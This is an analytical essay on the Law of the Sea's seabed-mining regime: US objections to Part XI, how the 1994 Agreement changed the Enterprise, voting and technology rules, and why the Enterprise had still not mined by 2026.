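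The US delegation brought 68 pages of amendments, known as the Green Book, to the final session in March. The Group of 77 studied them for two days and refused to negotiate on them. Eleven delegations, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries, then drafted a compromise that guaranteed the US a seat on the Council and changed the provisions on technology transfer and the review conference. James Malone, who led the US delegation, would not consider it. Nandan and colleagues mention the view that a deal would have been possible if the Americans had worked from this compromise. They add that many delegations saw the Green Book as a delaying tactic.

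The United States asked for a recorded vote, and on 30 April the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Most industrial countries in Western Europe abstained, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, noted in *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). The Soviet bloc also abstained, complaining that the scheme for pioneer investors recognized more Western sites than Eastern ones. France and Japan voted in favour.

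In a second statement on 9 July, Reagan said that the United States would not sign the convention (Reagan Library, 1982). He argued that the few states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product and paid more than 60 per cent of the contributions to the UN. Commercial seabed mining did not yet exist, and Reagan conceded that demand for the metals did not justify it and that nobody knew when it would.

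Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Most other industrialized states signed but put off ratification, which would have bound them. The European Community signed in December 1984 with a declaration that Part XI contained "considerable deficiencies and flaws". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) summed up the complaint that the mining rules were interventionist, bureaucratic and extremely costly.

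Negotiations reopened in 1990 and led to the 1994 Agreement. States must read it together with Part XI as one instrument, and it prevails wherever the two conflict. In *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994), Bernard Oxman matched each American complaint of 1982 with the clause that addressed it. He had been deputy head of the US delegation and wanted the United States to join, but his comparison is easy to check against the text. Most of the other side's replies are in *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985), the proceedings of a symposium held in Berkeley in February 1982. Engo spoke there as committee chairman, and Peru's Alvaro de Soto gave the response of the Group of 77. They were discussing the draft before its final changes.

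### A subsidized competitor

Malone told the Berkeley audience that the Enterprise's privileges would make private mining uncompetitive. He said rational companies would have little choice but to partner with the Enterprise or with developing countries, and that "under some scenarios" the Enterprise could end up with a monopoly. Ratiner added that American taxpayers would be guaranteeing a quarter of the credit of a company set up to compete with American miners.

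Engo replied that each side of the parallel system would have the same number of sites, and that states and private companies would do most of the mining because they were more numerous, richer and more efficient. The industrialized states would also be part-owners of the Enterprise through their membership of the Authority. Engo did not consider it discrimination to help the Enterprise start at the same time as everyone else.

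Engo was right that the Enterprise had no legal monopoly, but a mining company gains nothing from its government's share in a rival that borrows without interest. The stronger reply was that what the Reagan administration called a subsidy was the American side of Kissinger's 1976 bargain.

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) settled the matter in the six paragraphs of Section 2 of its annex, which are now the most important text on the Enterprise.

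Under the first paragraph, the Enterprise starts without its own staff. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions, and the Secretary-General picks an interim Director-General from the existing staff to oversee them. These functions are all research. The secretariat follows metal markets and mining technology, assesses environmental research and exploration data, evaluates the reserved areas, looks into possible joint ventures, collects information on trained workers, and studies how to run the Enterprise at later stages.

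The second paragraph requires the Enterprise to conduct its initial mining through joint ventures. It also sets out how the Enterprise can become independent of the secretariat. The Council must take up the question after either of two trigger events:

- The Council approves a plan of work for exploitation, which means commercial mining rather than exploration, for anyone other than the Enterprise.
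- The Council receives an application for a joint-venture operation with the Enterprise.

The Council must then issue a directive making the Enterprise independent if joint-venture operations with it "accord with sound commercial principles". The Agreement does not define this test or set a deadline. The directive is presumably a decision of substance, so a few states could block it under the voting rules described below. A trigger event guarantees a debate in the Council, but the Enterprise may remain part of the secretariat. It is also unclear what the Council would test if it had approved another operator's mine and nobody had proposed a joint venture.

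The third paragraph cancels member states' duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. They do not have to finance any of its sites, including those in joint ventures. Jaenicke (1995) concluded in *Joint Ventures for Deep Seabed Mining Operations* that the Enterprise would have to raise its capital on the financial markets like any other mining company.

The fourth paragraph applies contractors' obligations to the Enterprise and requires it to sign a contract with the Authority for each plan of work. This appears to end its exemption from payments, which could have lasted up to ten years, and the Agreement elsewhere mentions payments from "contractors, including the Enterprise".

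Under the fifth paragraph, if the Enterprise wants a joint venture to explore and mine a reserved area, it must first offer the partnership to the contractor that surveyed the area and gave it up. If the Enterprise has not applied for the area within 15 years after the area was reserved or the Enterprise became independent, whichever is later, the contractor may apply for it. The contractor must then offer in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner.

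Suppose a contractor gave up an area in 2001 and the Enterprise becomes independent in 2030. The Enterprise then has 15 years, until 2045, to apply for the area, and the contractor may apply only after that. Read literally, the rule means the 15 years never run out if the Enterprise never becomes independent. Developing states can still apply for reserved areas in the meantime.

The last paragraph requires the older provisions on the Enterprise, including its whole statute, to be read in light of the other five paragraphs.

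Observers disagreed about whether this Enterprise could grow into a mining company. Günther Jaenicke, a German law professor who had argued for joint ventures before 1994, thought it might. The industrial partner would supply the equipment and appoint the managers, whatever its share of the capital, and the Enterprise would contribute mainly the mine site. The Enterprise would need only a small staff, and over time it could learn enough to mine alone. The European Commission thought the Enterprise would never be able to pay for a mine of its own, because developing countries would rather spend its profits on economic assistance or other development aims than let it save them. The Commission expected it to remain a "semi-autonomous body" that looked after the Authority's mineral resources. The Commission's forecast seems more likely, since the Assembly decides how much income the Enterprise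 may keep, and developing countries are a majority there.

### Forced transfer of technology

Malone objected to a "forced sale" of private technology, which he considered one of America's greatest assets. Japan voted for the Convention but shared part of this concern. Its delegate said at the final session, according to a United Nations record, that a duty to transfer technology owned by a third party was hard to defend in law. European governments saw mandatory transfer as an infringement of intellectual property.

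Engo answered that the duty's conditions made it much narrower than its critics thought, and that contractors would not have to hand over proprietary data. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Convention's definition of technology, which includes designs and manuals.

Engo then described a puzzle. Companies had said that they would be glad to sell their equipment because research had cost them so much. If so, the developing countries hardly needed a compulsory rule, and the industrialized countries had little reason to fear one that nobody would ever invoke. Two worries probably explain the dispute. Developing countries worried that a handful of firms would agree not to sell to the Enterprise, and the US government worried that other treaties would copy the rule.

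Section 5 of the Agreement cancels the compulsory sale of technology. A contractor no longer has to promise a sale to get a contract, and it may use a supplier's equipment without the supplier's written assurance. The Enterprise and developing states must instead seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help them acquire it on fair commercial terms, "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights". States promise to cooperate fully and to ensure that the contractors they sponsor do so too. If a group of firms refused to sell, the Enterprise could rely only on this general duty to cooperate.

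### Production limits and access

The Reagan administration objected to the ceiling on nickel on principle, because it wanted markets to determine how much metal came from the seabed. Ratiner also gave a strategic reason. Steelmaking needs manganese, and the government and industry expected that by the 1990s most of the world's remaining ore would be in South Africa and the Soviet Union. Ratiner said that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, no US administration would let an organization control a new source of manganese if rival producers had more influence in it than the United States did.

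De Soto dismissed the fear of a cartel, saying that Peru had spent years trying to organize one for copper and that "it just can't be done". Engo argued that states had agreed in the 1970 Declaration of Principles to minimize the harm that seabed mining did to exporters of the same metals. Ratiner replied that this passage was in the preamble and that the United States had never accepted it as a guide for the treaty.

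The nickel ceiling was a poor way to protect exporters, who had a real interest at stake. According to the European Commission, developing countries produced only 27 per cent of the world's nickel, 28 per cent of its manganese and 45 per cent of its copper, so the ceiling would mainly have helped producers in rich countries. Cobalt was the exception, with 74 per cent coming from developing countries, but one seabed mine would supply more than a fifth of world cobalt consumption. At Staats's average grade, the three million tonnes of nodules a year planned for the Enterprise's first mine contain about 6,600 tonnes of cobalt. The ceiling would have allowed that mine to open, and cobalt exporters would have borne the loss.

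Section 6 abolishes the ceiling and the production authorizations, along with the 38,000 tonnes of nickel reserved for the Enterprise. It replaces them with the subsidy rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main world trade treaty. A contractor that accepts a forbidden subsidy violates the fundamental terms of its contract. States may not discriminate between metals from the seabed and metals from land.

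Under Section 7, exporters may get help from an economic assistance fund. The Authority can fill it only with voluntary contributions and whatever miners pay beyond the Authority's administrative costs, so the fund will stay empty until mining begins unless somebody donates.

Malone had also complained that the draft did not guarantee a contract to a qualified American company. The pioneer scheme of 1982 was partly a response to this complaint, and Engo commended it in a United Nations report for responding to the industrialized states' concern about direct access. The 1994 Agreement went further. The Authority no longer has production quotas to share out, so it does not have to choose among qualified applicants and gives each site to the first to apply. American consortia that had worked outside the Convention could also qualify for exploration contracts, on terms no less favourable than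 those of the registered pioneers, if their sponsoring state certified that they had met the pioneer investors' spending threshold.

A clause in Section 1 deals with the risk that the Authority would delay mining by never finishing its regulations. If a company intends to apply for a mining contract, its state may ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under the Convention and whatever provisional rules exist. Even in 1994 people read these words differently. Oxman thought the Council had to approve the application. The European Commission wrote in its summary that the Council would consider the plan and approve it "in case", which seems to leave room for a refusal.

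### Votes in the Council

The voting rules mattered to every other objection because they would determine how the Authority used its powers. Malone complained that an Assembly with one vote per country would set policy, and that the United States had no guaranteed place on the Council. Ratiner pointed out that the draft guaranteed three of the 36 Council seats to the socialist countries. The European Commission noted that many small states would each pay 0.01 per cent of the budget and have an equal vote in the Assembly.

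Engo thought the draft already protected minorities, because the most sensitive decisions needed a consensus and the United States was practically certain to be elected to the Council as a large consumer of metals. The conference did not want to copy the veto in the UN Security Council, where in Engo's view a minority had often abused its power. Engo also said the industrialized countries had never managed to define the special interests that supposedly entitled them to more influence. Their financial contributions were a weak basis for that claim, because states were to pay only until the Authority could support itself.

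Under Section 3 of the Agreement, the Council should decide by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision of substance needs a two-thirds majority, and it fails if a majority in any one "chamber" (a group of Council members with a similar interest) opposes it.

| Chamber | Members | Votes needed to block, if all members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers and importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
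| Major exporters of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states elected for special interests or by region | Varies; 6 special-interest seats plus the developing states among 18 regional ones | More than half |

Suppose 33 members of the Council vote to make the Enterprise independent and three large investors vote against. Under the 1982 rules the directive would pass, since it would need only 24 votes. Under the 1994 rules it would fail, because three of the four members of a small chamber can block a decision together, though no state can block one alone. The developing states' chamber adds little to the power they already had because, as the European Commission observed, a two-thirds majority against them is virtually impossible.

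The system gave industrialized states effective control of two chambers, but it also gave the power to block decisions to countries that export the same metals from mines on land. Oxman named Canada and Chile as likely members of the exporters' chamber, and argued that the power to block helps states get what they want as well as stop what they dislike, because others must negotiate with them. That is plausible when every state wants some decision, but a state that is content with no decision can wait. Without a decision, the Enterprise stays inside the secretariat.

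Applications for contracts follow a different rule, which favours the applicant. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the plan normally passes. Oxman wrote that any three industrial states in a four-member chamber could prevent a rejection. The agreement's text suggests that two are enough if all four vote, because a tie is not a majority for rejection. Applicants were slightly safer under the 1982 rule, which required a consensus to reject a recommended plan, so any one Council member other than the applicant's sponsoring state could have blocked a rejection.

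The Agreement also reduced the Assembly's power. On budgetary matters and any matter the Council also handles, the Assembly must either accept the Council's recommendation or return the matter to the Council. Decisions with financial implications must also be based on recommendations from a new 15-member Finance Committee. The five largest contributors have seats on the committee until the Authority can pay its own expenses. The committee decides questions of substance by consensus, so here a single large contributor can hold up a decision.

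The United States got its guaranteed seat too. The consumers' chamber must include the country that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force, if that country is a member and wants the seat.

### Amendments without consent

Ratiner thought the review conference alone would have stopped the Senate from approving the treaty. The draft allowed two-thirds of member states to impose new mining rules on the rest, and the final text raised the threshold to three-fourths. A state could withdraw instead, but Malone said this was no use to a country whose companies had already invested heavily under the treaty.

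Developing countries had a good reason to want amendments to pass by majority. They had accepted the parallel system as an experiment, and requiring consensus would have let those who profited from it keep it forever by refusing every change. Engo explained this concern at Berkeley but doubted that it would matter much in practice, because nobody could know which system either side would prefer in twenty years.

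Section 4 cancels the review conference. The Assembly may review the mining system at any time, but only on the Council's recommendation. Amendments follow the Convention's ordinary procedure, which requires consensus in the Council and then the Assembly's approval. Oxman concluded that no amendment could be adopted without US consent, which is true as long as the United States sits on the Council.

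However, the Agreement did not change how amendments take effect once adopted. As the European Commission pointed out, an amendment to the seabed rules still binds every member one year after three-fourths of them have ratified it. The Commission defended this, arguing that one mining system cannot operate under two sets of rules. Reagan had wanted amendments to bind the United States only with its approval. The Agreement met this demand for states with a seat on the Council, but a member without one can still be bound by an amendment it opposed.

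### Costs, precedent and ideology

The industrialized states objected to the cost as well as to the rules. The European Commission complained that a complete Authority with a large secretariat would have existed at least 15 years before there was any mining to regulate. It also objected that contractors would owe payments before they made any profit.

Section 1 therefore requires the Authority to grow only as its work grows, and to keep its organs and meetings cost-effective. The UN paid the Authority's administrative expenses at first, and after that the Authority's members would share them. Until the Authority approves the first mine, it concentrates on exploration contracts, research and drafting rules. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the contractor can obtain extensions of up to five years each if economic conditions do not justify mining.

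Section 8 halves the application fee to $250,000 for either exploration or mining and removes the $1 million annual charge and the detailed payment schedules. A miner will owe a fixed annual fee only once commercial production starts. The Authority will set the other payments later, within the range that miners on land pay for similar minerals, and it cannot raise them under an existing contract unless the contractor agrees. This may be the least contentious part of the Agreement, because everyone could postpone the argument about actual rates.

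The objection that the treaty would set bad precedents was harder to negotiate over. Engo said the objection was hard to understand without examples. Malone's examples were production limits, protection for mines on land and compulsory transfer of technology. Bandow (1982), a former US deputy representative to the conference, wrote in a letter that the treaty "institutionalizes international income redistribution under the control of the third world".

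According to the European Commission, many developing countries had themselves seen the Enterprise as the first product of the "New International Economic Order", their 1970s programme for changing the terms of the world economy. De Soto argued that the Declaration of Principles had already given "common heritage" a definite meaning that included joint administration of the seabed. Ratiner replied that the United States had accepted the phrase only to get negotiations started, and that everyone knew the treaty would have to define it.

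The Agreement addresses the complaint about precedent by removing Malone's three examples. Its preamble reaffirms the common heritage of mankind and also refers to "market-oriented approaches", so each side could find wording it favored. No clause mentions national liberation movements. Engo had already pointed out that the Council could pay them only by consensus, and Oxman thought that political change in southern Africa and the Middle East had made the issue less pressing.

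### How the deal was reached

For most of the 1980s nobody could negotiate about any of this. A Preparatory Commission met from 1983 to draft the Authority's first rules, but it could not take up the main disputes over Part XI, and the United States boycotted it. By 1989 only 42 states had ratified the Convention, all of them developing countries except Iceland. Together these states paid 4 per cent of the UN budget, according to Nandan and colleagues.

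Without the large economies, the 1982 promises would therefore have provided little funding. If the Enterprise's first mine cost $1 billion, states responsible for 4 per cent of the budget would have lent only $20 million of the $500 million due in loans and guaranteed another $20 million. To cover the rest, they would have had to agree by consensus to pay many times their normal share.

The prospect of mining had also receded. Private investment had almost stopped by the end of the decade, and the Preparatory Commission had already decided that the Enterprise should not mine until it was commercially viable. In September 1989 Mumba Kapumpa of Zambia, who chaired the Group of 77, signaled a new willingness to discuss the outstanding differences. Jaenicke reports that a few years later a group of technical experts told the Commission that seabed mining would not begin before 2000 and probably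 not before 2010.

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, wrote to the American, British and German governments to ask how the problems might be solved. Britain and Germany were willing to talk. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, answered that the United States would not join a wider discussion without confidence that it would lead to "constructive market-oriented results". About thirty states attended the first consultation that July, and fourteen more consultations took place by June 1994. The participants kept no official records, which made it easier to try out concessions.

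The negotiators began with a list of nine difficult issues that broadly matched the American complaints of 1981. By 1992 they had general agreement on costs, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference and technology. For production limits, compensation to exporters and the financial terms of contracts, they agreed on general principles and deferred the details until mining was near. They dropped the ninth issue, the environment, because it no longer seemed controversial. From 1992 the talks were open to all states, and between 75 and 90 delegations took part.

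The end of the Cold War helped industrialized states win changes. The Soviet bloc had broken up, and many governments that had once favoured state planning were turning to markets. According to the European Commission, developing countries accepted the changes only because of these political and economic shifts and because they would otherwise have had to bear the costs without the industrialized world.

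The talks became more urgent in November 1993, when the sixtieth ratification meant that the Convention would enter into force a year later, on 16 November 1994. Without a deal, the original Part XI would have become law for some sixty mostly poor countries, with the major economies outside it. Neither side wanted this, because developing countries would have had an Authority they could not afford and industrialized states would have had no part in its first decisions.

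Some states had already ratified the Convention and were bound by the text that everyone now wanted to change, so the negotiators wrote a separate treaty, the Agreement, that overrides the Convention. Any state that ratified the Convention after July 1994 would automatically accept both. A state that had ratified earlier could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure and would then be bound by it unless it objected within a year. States that had voted for the Agreement would apply it provisionally from the day the Convention entered into force, unless they gave notice otherwise.

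In return, developing countries got a safeguard against permanently giving up the 1982 terms without developed states joining. The Agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had accepted it, including at least five developed states from the group behind the pioneer investors. If too few of these developed states had joined by November 1998, provisional application would end.

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Russia abstained because it thought the new rules for pioneer investors favoured the United States, a complaint similar to one the Soviet Union had made in 1982.

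### Did the Agreement save Part XI or gut it?

Oxman, like Nandan and his colleagues, presents the Agreement as rescuing a treaty that would otherwise have failed. They were not neutral, since Satya Nandan had run the consultations for the UN until 1992 and then chaired the group that negotiated the text. But the evidence for their view is strong. Within about three months, more than fifty states had signed the Agreement, including virtually all the industrialized states, hardly any of which had ratified the Convention in the previous twelve years. The rules on navigation, fisheries and the environment benefited from this as much as the rules on mining did.

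The opposite view is that the Agreement kept the words "common heritage" but removed most of what gave them practical force. Some of the best evidence is the European Commission's memorandum recommending the deal. The Commission assured European governments that some of the old language would remain in Part XI, but "without any undesirable consequences". It described the Enterprise as a symbol that many developing countries still valued, and said the Agreement had kept it but removed the elements that did not fit a market economy.

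The critical view is largely right about the Enterprise. Developing countries had given up their demand for a monopoly in exchange for money, compulsory technology transfer and mine sites. In 1994 they lost the money and the technology transfer, and kept the mine sites on weaker terms. Private companies kept the guaranteed access they had received in the same exchange, and in some ways it became more secure.

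It is less convincing about the common heritage principle as a whole. States still cannot claim any part of the Area, and the Authority still controls who may mine there and must share the benefits. An international mining company was only one way of putting the principle into practice, as the UN Secretary-General noted in 1969. The developing countries also had no working Enterprise to give up. The 1982 version would have had almost no capital without the states that refused to join, and by 1994 those states had shown that they could hold out for a decade.

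Developing countries did give up the chance that the industrialized states would some day need the treaty badly enough to pay for the Enterprise. That chance might have been worth a lot if seabed mining had become profitable in the 1980s, as many people expected.

The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 but has never joined the Convention, even though it got most of what it had asked for. Oxman thought the new text substantially met the American objections. Groves (2007), in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, argued for the Heritage Foundation that Reagan would have turned it down anyway, and cited the statement of January 1982 as announcing his intention to reject the treaty. That is a poor reading of the statement, in which Reagan returned to the negotiations and promised to support a treaty that met the six objectives. But the argument shows that some American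 opposition outlasted the clauses Reagan had complained about. The Agreement let states that had not yet ratified take part in the Authority as provisional members until 16 November 1998 at the latest. The United States had not ratified by then, so it cannot take the Council seat the negotiators created for it.

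## Why has the Enterprise never mined?

From November 1994 the Enterprise existed only as a set of tasks for the Authority's secretariat. By early 2013 its interim Director-General was the Authority's Principal Legal Officer, who reported to the head of the secretariat, the Secretary-General. *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority* (Jaeckel, 2024) lists two offers of a joint venture with the Enterprise, from 2012 and 2018. The Council could have used either offer to make the Enterprise independent.

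### The Nautilus offer

In October 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise to develop eight reserved blocks in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field in the Pacific, that Belgian, British, Russian and Chinese contractors had given up. The International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013) contains the draft terms. Nautilus would spend about $550,000 over three years to estimate the resource, compile data and build a financial model. It would also pay the Authority $100,000 a year towards the Enterprise's costs. The Council would receive a full proposal in 2015, and a binding contract would follow in 2016.

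The offer would have cost the Enterprise almost nothing, but it also promised very little. Nautilus and the Enterprise would not have settled the Enterprise's share, or who paid for what, until 2015. Nobody may prospect in a reserved area without a contract, so Nautilus would have worked from existing data. The contractors that had surveyed the blocks also kept their right to be offered the partnership first. If they took it up, they would have had to repay three times what Nautilus and the Enterprise had spent, or about $1.65 million for the planned studies. That amount would hardly have deterred a company serious about opening a mine.

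The Secretary-General took no position on the merits of the offer but advised against the secretariat negotiating it. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by Nautilus Minerals Inc* (2013), the secretariat was too small to prepare a credible business proposal by 2015. It also had duties towards existing contractors and Nautilus, so it would have been bargaining with a company it was helping to regulate. The Secretary-General suggested hiring an independent negotiator, at no cost to member states. The post of interim Director-General fell vacant when the Principal Legal Officer retired that February.

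In February 2013 two other entities, one sponsored by Singapore and the other by Fiji, gave notice that they would apply for two of the reserved areas in the Nautilus proposal. Under the nodule regulations, the Enterprise has six months after such a notice to decide whether it wants the area, or a year if it reports that it is discussing a joint venture. The time for these two areas would have run out in 2014, before Nautilus was due to deliver its full proposal.

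In July 2013, the Council agreed that it was "premature" for the Enterprise to function independently, the International Seabed Authority reported at the time. Members asked the Secretary-General to study the legal, technical and financial implications. They also agreed that the Nautilus proposal should no longer hold up other applications for reserved areas. The agreed text does not explain why independence was premature, but the decision to let other applications proceed suggests that members did not want a speculative joint venture to block developing states that were ready to apply on their own.

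### The Polish offer

Little happened for the next five years. The Legal and Technical Commission had the Enterprise on its agenda from 2014 but did not get to it, presumably because of its workload. In 2017 the Assembly decided that it was not appropriate to appoint an interim Director-General for the time being.

Poland expressed interest in a joint venture with the Enterprise in April 2018. That July, the African Group called for an independent Enterprise and warned against mining rules that would use up common resources with little or no benefit to Africans. The Secretary-General then hired Eden Charles of Trinidad and Tobago as special representative for the Enterprise. That December, Charles spent two days negotiating with a Polish delegation in New York. He and Edwin Egede later wrote the 2021 article on the common heritage.

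*Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (Charles, 2019) contains a report with the resulting draft attached. Poland wanted to explore for cobalt-rich crusts, which are layers of metal compounds on underwater mountains. It would carry out and pay for a 15-year exploration programme and take 95 per cent of the venture, leaving 5 per cent for the Authority, although the negotiators had not yet agreed on this split. The venture would be a Polish company, and Poland would appoint four of the five members of its supervisory board and two of its three managers. The draft left the cost of each stage blank.

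Five per cent is not obviously too little for a partner that contributes only a site and no money. However, Poland could have outvoted the Enterprise on both boards and kept its own research methods secret. That would have made it hard for the Enterprise to learn the business, and people who thought it might one day mine alone had mainly hoped that joint ventures would teach it how.

Poland was presumably attracted by the site. Reserved areas are for the Enterprise and developing states, so Poland needed a partner to get into one. Under the draft, if the venture failed, Poland could apply for the same area again with a developing state. Jędrysek (2019), in *Statement by Professor Mariusz Orion Jędrysek*, told the Council that Poland wanted one reserved area for crusts and probably another for nodules.

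Governments had many questions about the draft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 February 2019* (2019), which covers the Authority's meetings. Japan asked how much liability the Enterprise would bear. China pointed out that there were no clear rules on the Enterprise's share, the applicable law or the settlement of disputes. Japan and China both wondered whether the terms would set a precedent. The African Group, which wanted the Enterprise to succeed, thought the venture should apply for a standard contract like everyone else instead of negotiating its own. Spain and France asked about the cost to the budget.

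The Council neither accepted nor rejected the offer. In its decision of 1 March, the International Seabed Authority (2019) extended the talks and Charles's contract, with a full proposal expected that year. It asked for a voluntary trust fund to pay for the special representative's work. No full proposal followed. In August 2021 Charles wrote to the Polish authorities about resuming negotiations (International Seabed Authority, *Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, 2021). In a later statement, the Republic of Poland (2022) supported work on the Enterprise in general but did not mention its own offer. It is unclear why Poland lost interest.

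### Ten years without a Director-General

Charles's other work as special representative was mostly commenting on draft rules, giving talks and drafting options for running the Enterprise. The Council had invited Charles into the negotiations on mining rules only "exceptionally", because a consultant had no standing there. In March 2020 the Legal and Technical Commission recommended creating a proper post of interim Director-General if the money was available.

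The Council agreed three years later. The original 2023–2024 budget proposal had included $641,301 for the post and related costs, according to the International Seabed Authority's March decision (2023). The Finance Committee recommended no more than $456,940, and in July the International Seabed Authority (2023) told the Secretary-General to go ahead. Charles was appointed to the post. The lowest estimate Staats reported in 1977 for opening a single mine was more than 600 times the approved sum, without adjusting for inflation.

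The 1994 Agreement had required this post from the start, so the Authority did not comply with it for about ten years. At the 2019 meeting, the Secretary-General defended the vacancy by citing the Assembly's decision. Jamaica replied that the Assembly had no power to rule out something the Convention required. Jaeckel attributes the lapse to concerns about conflicts of interest, and notes that the secretariat had not carried out even the Enterprise's modest research tasks since 2012.

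### Who took the reserved areas?

Meanwhile, mining companies were getting into the reserved areas by finding developing states to sponsor them. By about 2021, according to Jaeckel, the Authority had granted seven exploration contracts for these areas. They went to sponsored companies, often with headquarters in rich countries.

A company can get a site more easily through a developing state's sponsorship than through a joint venture with the Enterprise. For a joint venture, the Council must accept that the venture follows "sound commercial principles", and the Enterprise must first offer the partnership to the contractor that surveyed the area. A sponsored company must be under some form of "effective control" by its sponsor or another developing state, and it can have the area only if the Enterprise doesn't want it. If the Enterprise does nothing for six months, the area is open. The site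 is the main thing the Enterprise can offer a partner, and any developing member state can offer the same thing.

Developing states gain something from this arrangement, but they also bear alone the risks that the Enterprise would have spread among all members. A sponsoring state may be liable for environmental damage if it fails to supervise its contractor properly, and Jaeckel adds that foreign investors might bring claims against the state.

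The right of first refusal is of little use to an Enterprise without a partner, as a recent case shows. On 8 September 2025 the Secretary-General learned that Impossible Metals Bahrain had applied to explore reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The interim Director-General replied the next day that the Enterprise had no objection. The Enterprise could have taken six months to decide, but it would still have had no ship to explore the areas itself.

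Applicants now supply almost no reserved areas for two other kinds of deposit. Regulations of 2010 and 2012 let applicants for cobalt-rich crusts, and for the metal sulphides that form around hot springs on the seabed, offer the Enterprise a share in a future mine instead of a site. The Authority's members allowed this because an applicant would need to do a lot of expensive exploration before it could divide an area into two parts of equal value. Unlike nodules, which lie on the surface of the seabed, these deposits are three-dimensional.

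Of the 12 contractors for crusts and sulphides that Jaeckel counted, only one gave up a site. The Polish delegation therefore had at most one reserved area for crusts to choose from. The other 11 contractors instead promised the Enterprise a share of any mine they open. A share may suit an Enterprise with no money better than an undeveloped site would, but it is worth nothing until a mine opens. Jaeckel writes that it remains unclear how the arrangement will work. In 2013 the Secretary-General did not know whether such an offer required the Council to decide anything about the Enterprise. In 2019 the African Group was still asking about the 11 contracts.

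### The Enterprise in 2026

By May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of Charles and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). The secretariat handled some of their administration. The two had begun drafting internal rules so that an independent Enterprise would not have to start from nothing.

Charles had also drafted a joint-venture agreement and presented it to contractors for discussion in Goa in September 2025. The partner would supply the capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, while the Enterprise would mainly supply reserved areas. Jaenicke had imagined roughly the same arrangement in the 1990s. Charles reported "very encouraging discussions" with an entity that was considering ventures in transport, processing and marketing as well as mining. The report does not name the entity, and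 the two sides had not begun formal negotiations.

Some potential partners told Charles they were reluctant to go ahead because the Authority had not adopted rules for mining. A newer problem was that companies had applied outside the Convention to mine about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise.

The Council discussed the report on 20 July 2026 but only took note of it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), many delegations praised Charles's work and wanted the Enterprise to become operational. The African Group asked for a clear roadmap and more information about possible partners. Russia and India pointed out that "sound commercial principles" was still undefined. France considered some of the steps premature, the word the Council had used in 2013. In the budget debate on 23 July, Poland questioned the proposed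 increase for the Enterprise.

### Could anyone have mined at a profit?

The simplest explanation for why the Enterprise has never mined is that nobody else has mined the Area commercially either. Predictions made after the 1960s were little more accurate than Pardo's. The experts who advised the Preparatory Commission in the early 1990s were more cautious than most, but even their date of 2010 passed without a mine. In July 2026 Japan objected to budget increases for the start of mining because mining still had no clear timeline.

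Nautilus's later history supports this explanation. The company had a separate project to mine the seabed in Papua New Guinea's territorial waters, where it needed no contract from the Authority. Mining Weekly's *Nautilus creates new JV to finance seafloor mining vessel* reports that Nautilus had to look for new money for its ship in 2018, after the contractor hired to procure it failed to pay the shipyard. This was three years after Nautilus was supposed to bring the Council a full proposal. If the Council had said yes in 2013, the Enterprise might well have ended up with a partner that couldn't pay for a mine.

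Prices have since improved. Charles reports that copper reached a monthly average of $13,012 a tonne in January 2026, up from about $9,000 a year earlier, and that nickel came close to $18,000. At Staats's average grades, a tonne of nodules contains 12.5 kilograms of nickel and 10 kilograms of copper. At these prices, the nickel would be worth about $225 and the copper about $130, a total of $355 before processing losses. Cobalt and manganese would add to this.

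The excitement about nodules began in the 1960s with Mero's estimate that the recoverable metal in a ton was worth $40 to $100. US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so that range would be about $400 to $1,000 today. The nickel and copper in a ton are now worth somewhat less than the low end. Mero assumed different grades, and the comparison leaves out the other two metals, so it is rough, but it does not suggest that high prices have made nodules an obvious bargain. The copper market may also weaken, as industry forecasts in Charles's report show a surplus of 96,000 tonnes in 2026 growing to 377,000 tonnes in 2027.

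Contractors give a different reason for the delay, the lack of mining rules. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the Council in July 2026 that many contractors cited it to explain why they were spending much less than planned on exploration. They may be right, since no bank is likely to finance a mine without knowing what the operator will owe or which environmental standards it must meet. But contractors also have an interest in blaming the regulator rather than their own costs. Nobody can test their explanation until rules exist and somebody tries to finance a mine.

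Poor economics can explain why there are no mines, at least for most of the period since 1994, but not why the Enterprise has never explored. By 2021 the Enterprise had no exploration contract. The Authority had by then awarded 31 of them to 22 contractors, according to Egede and Charles. These contractors also had no income from the seabed, but they paid for expeditions because they or their governments thought the sites might be worth something later.

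### Did the 1994 terms cripple it?

Jaeckel argues that the 1994 Agreement greatly reduced what the Enterprise could do by taking away its funding and its guaranteed access to technology. This fits the exploration record well. A contractor needs ships, scientists and years of funding, and since 1994 no member state has had to give the Enterprise any of these. The Enterprise also had to begin with joint ventures, which left it waiting for somebody else to offer one.

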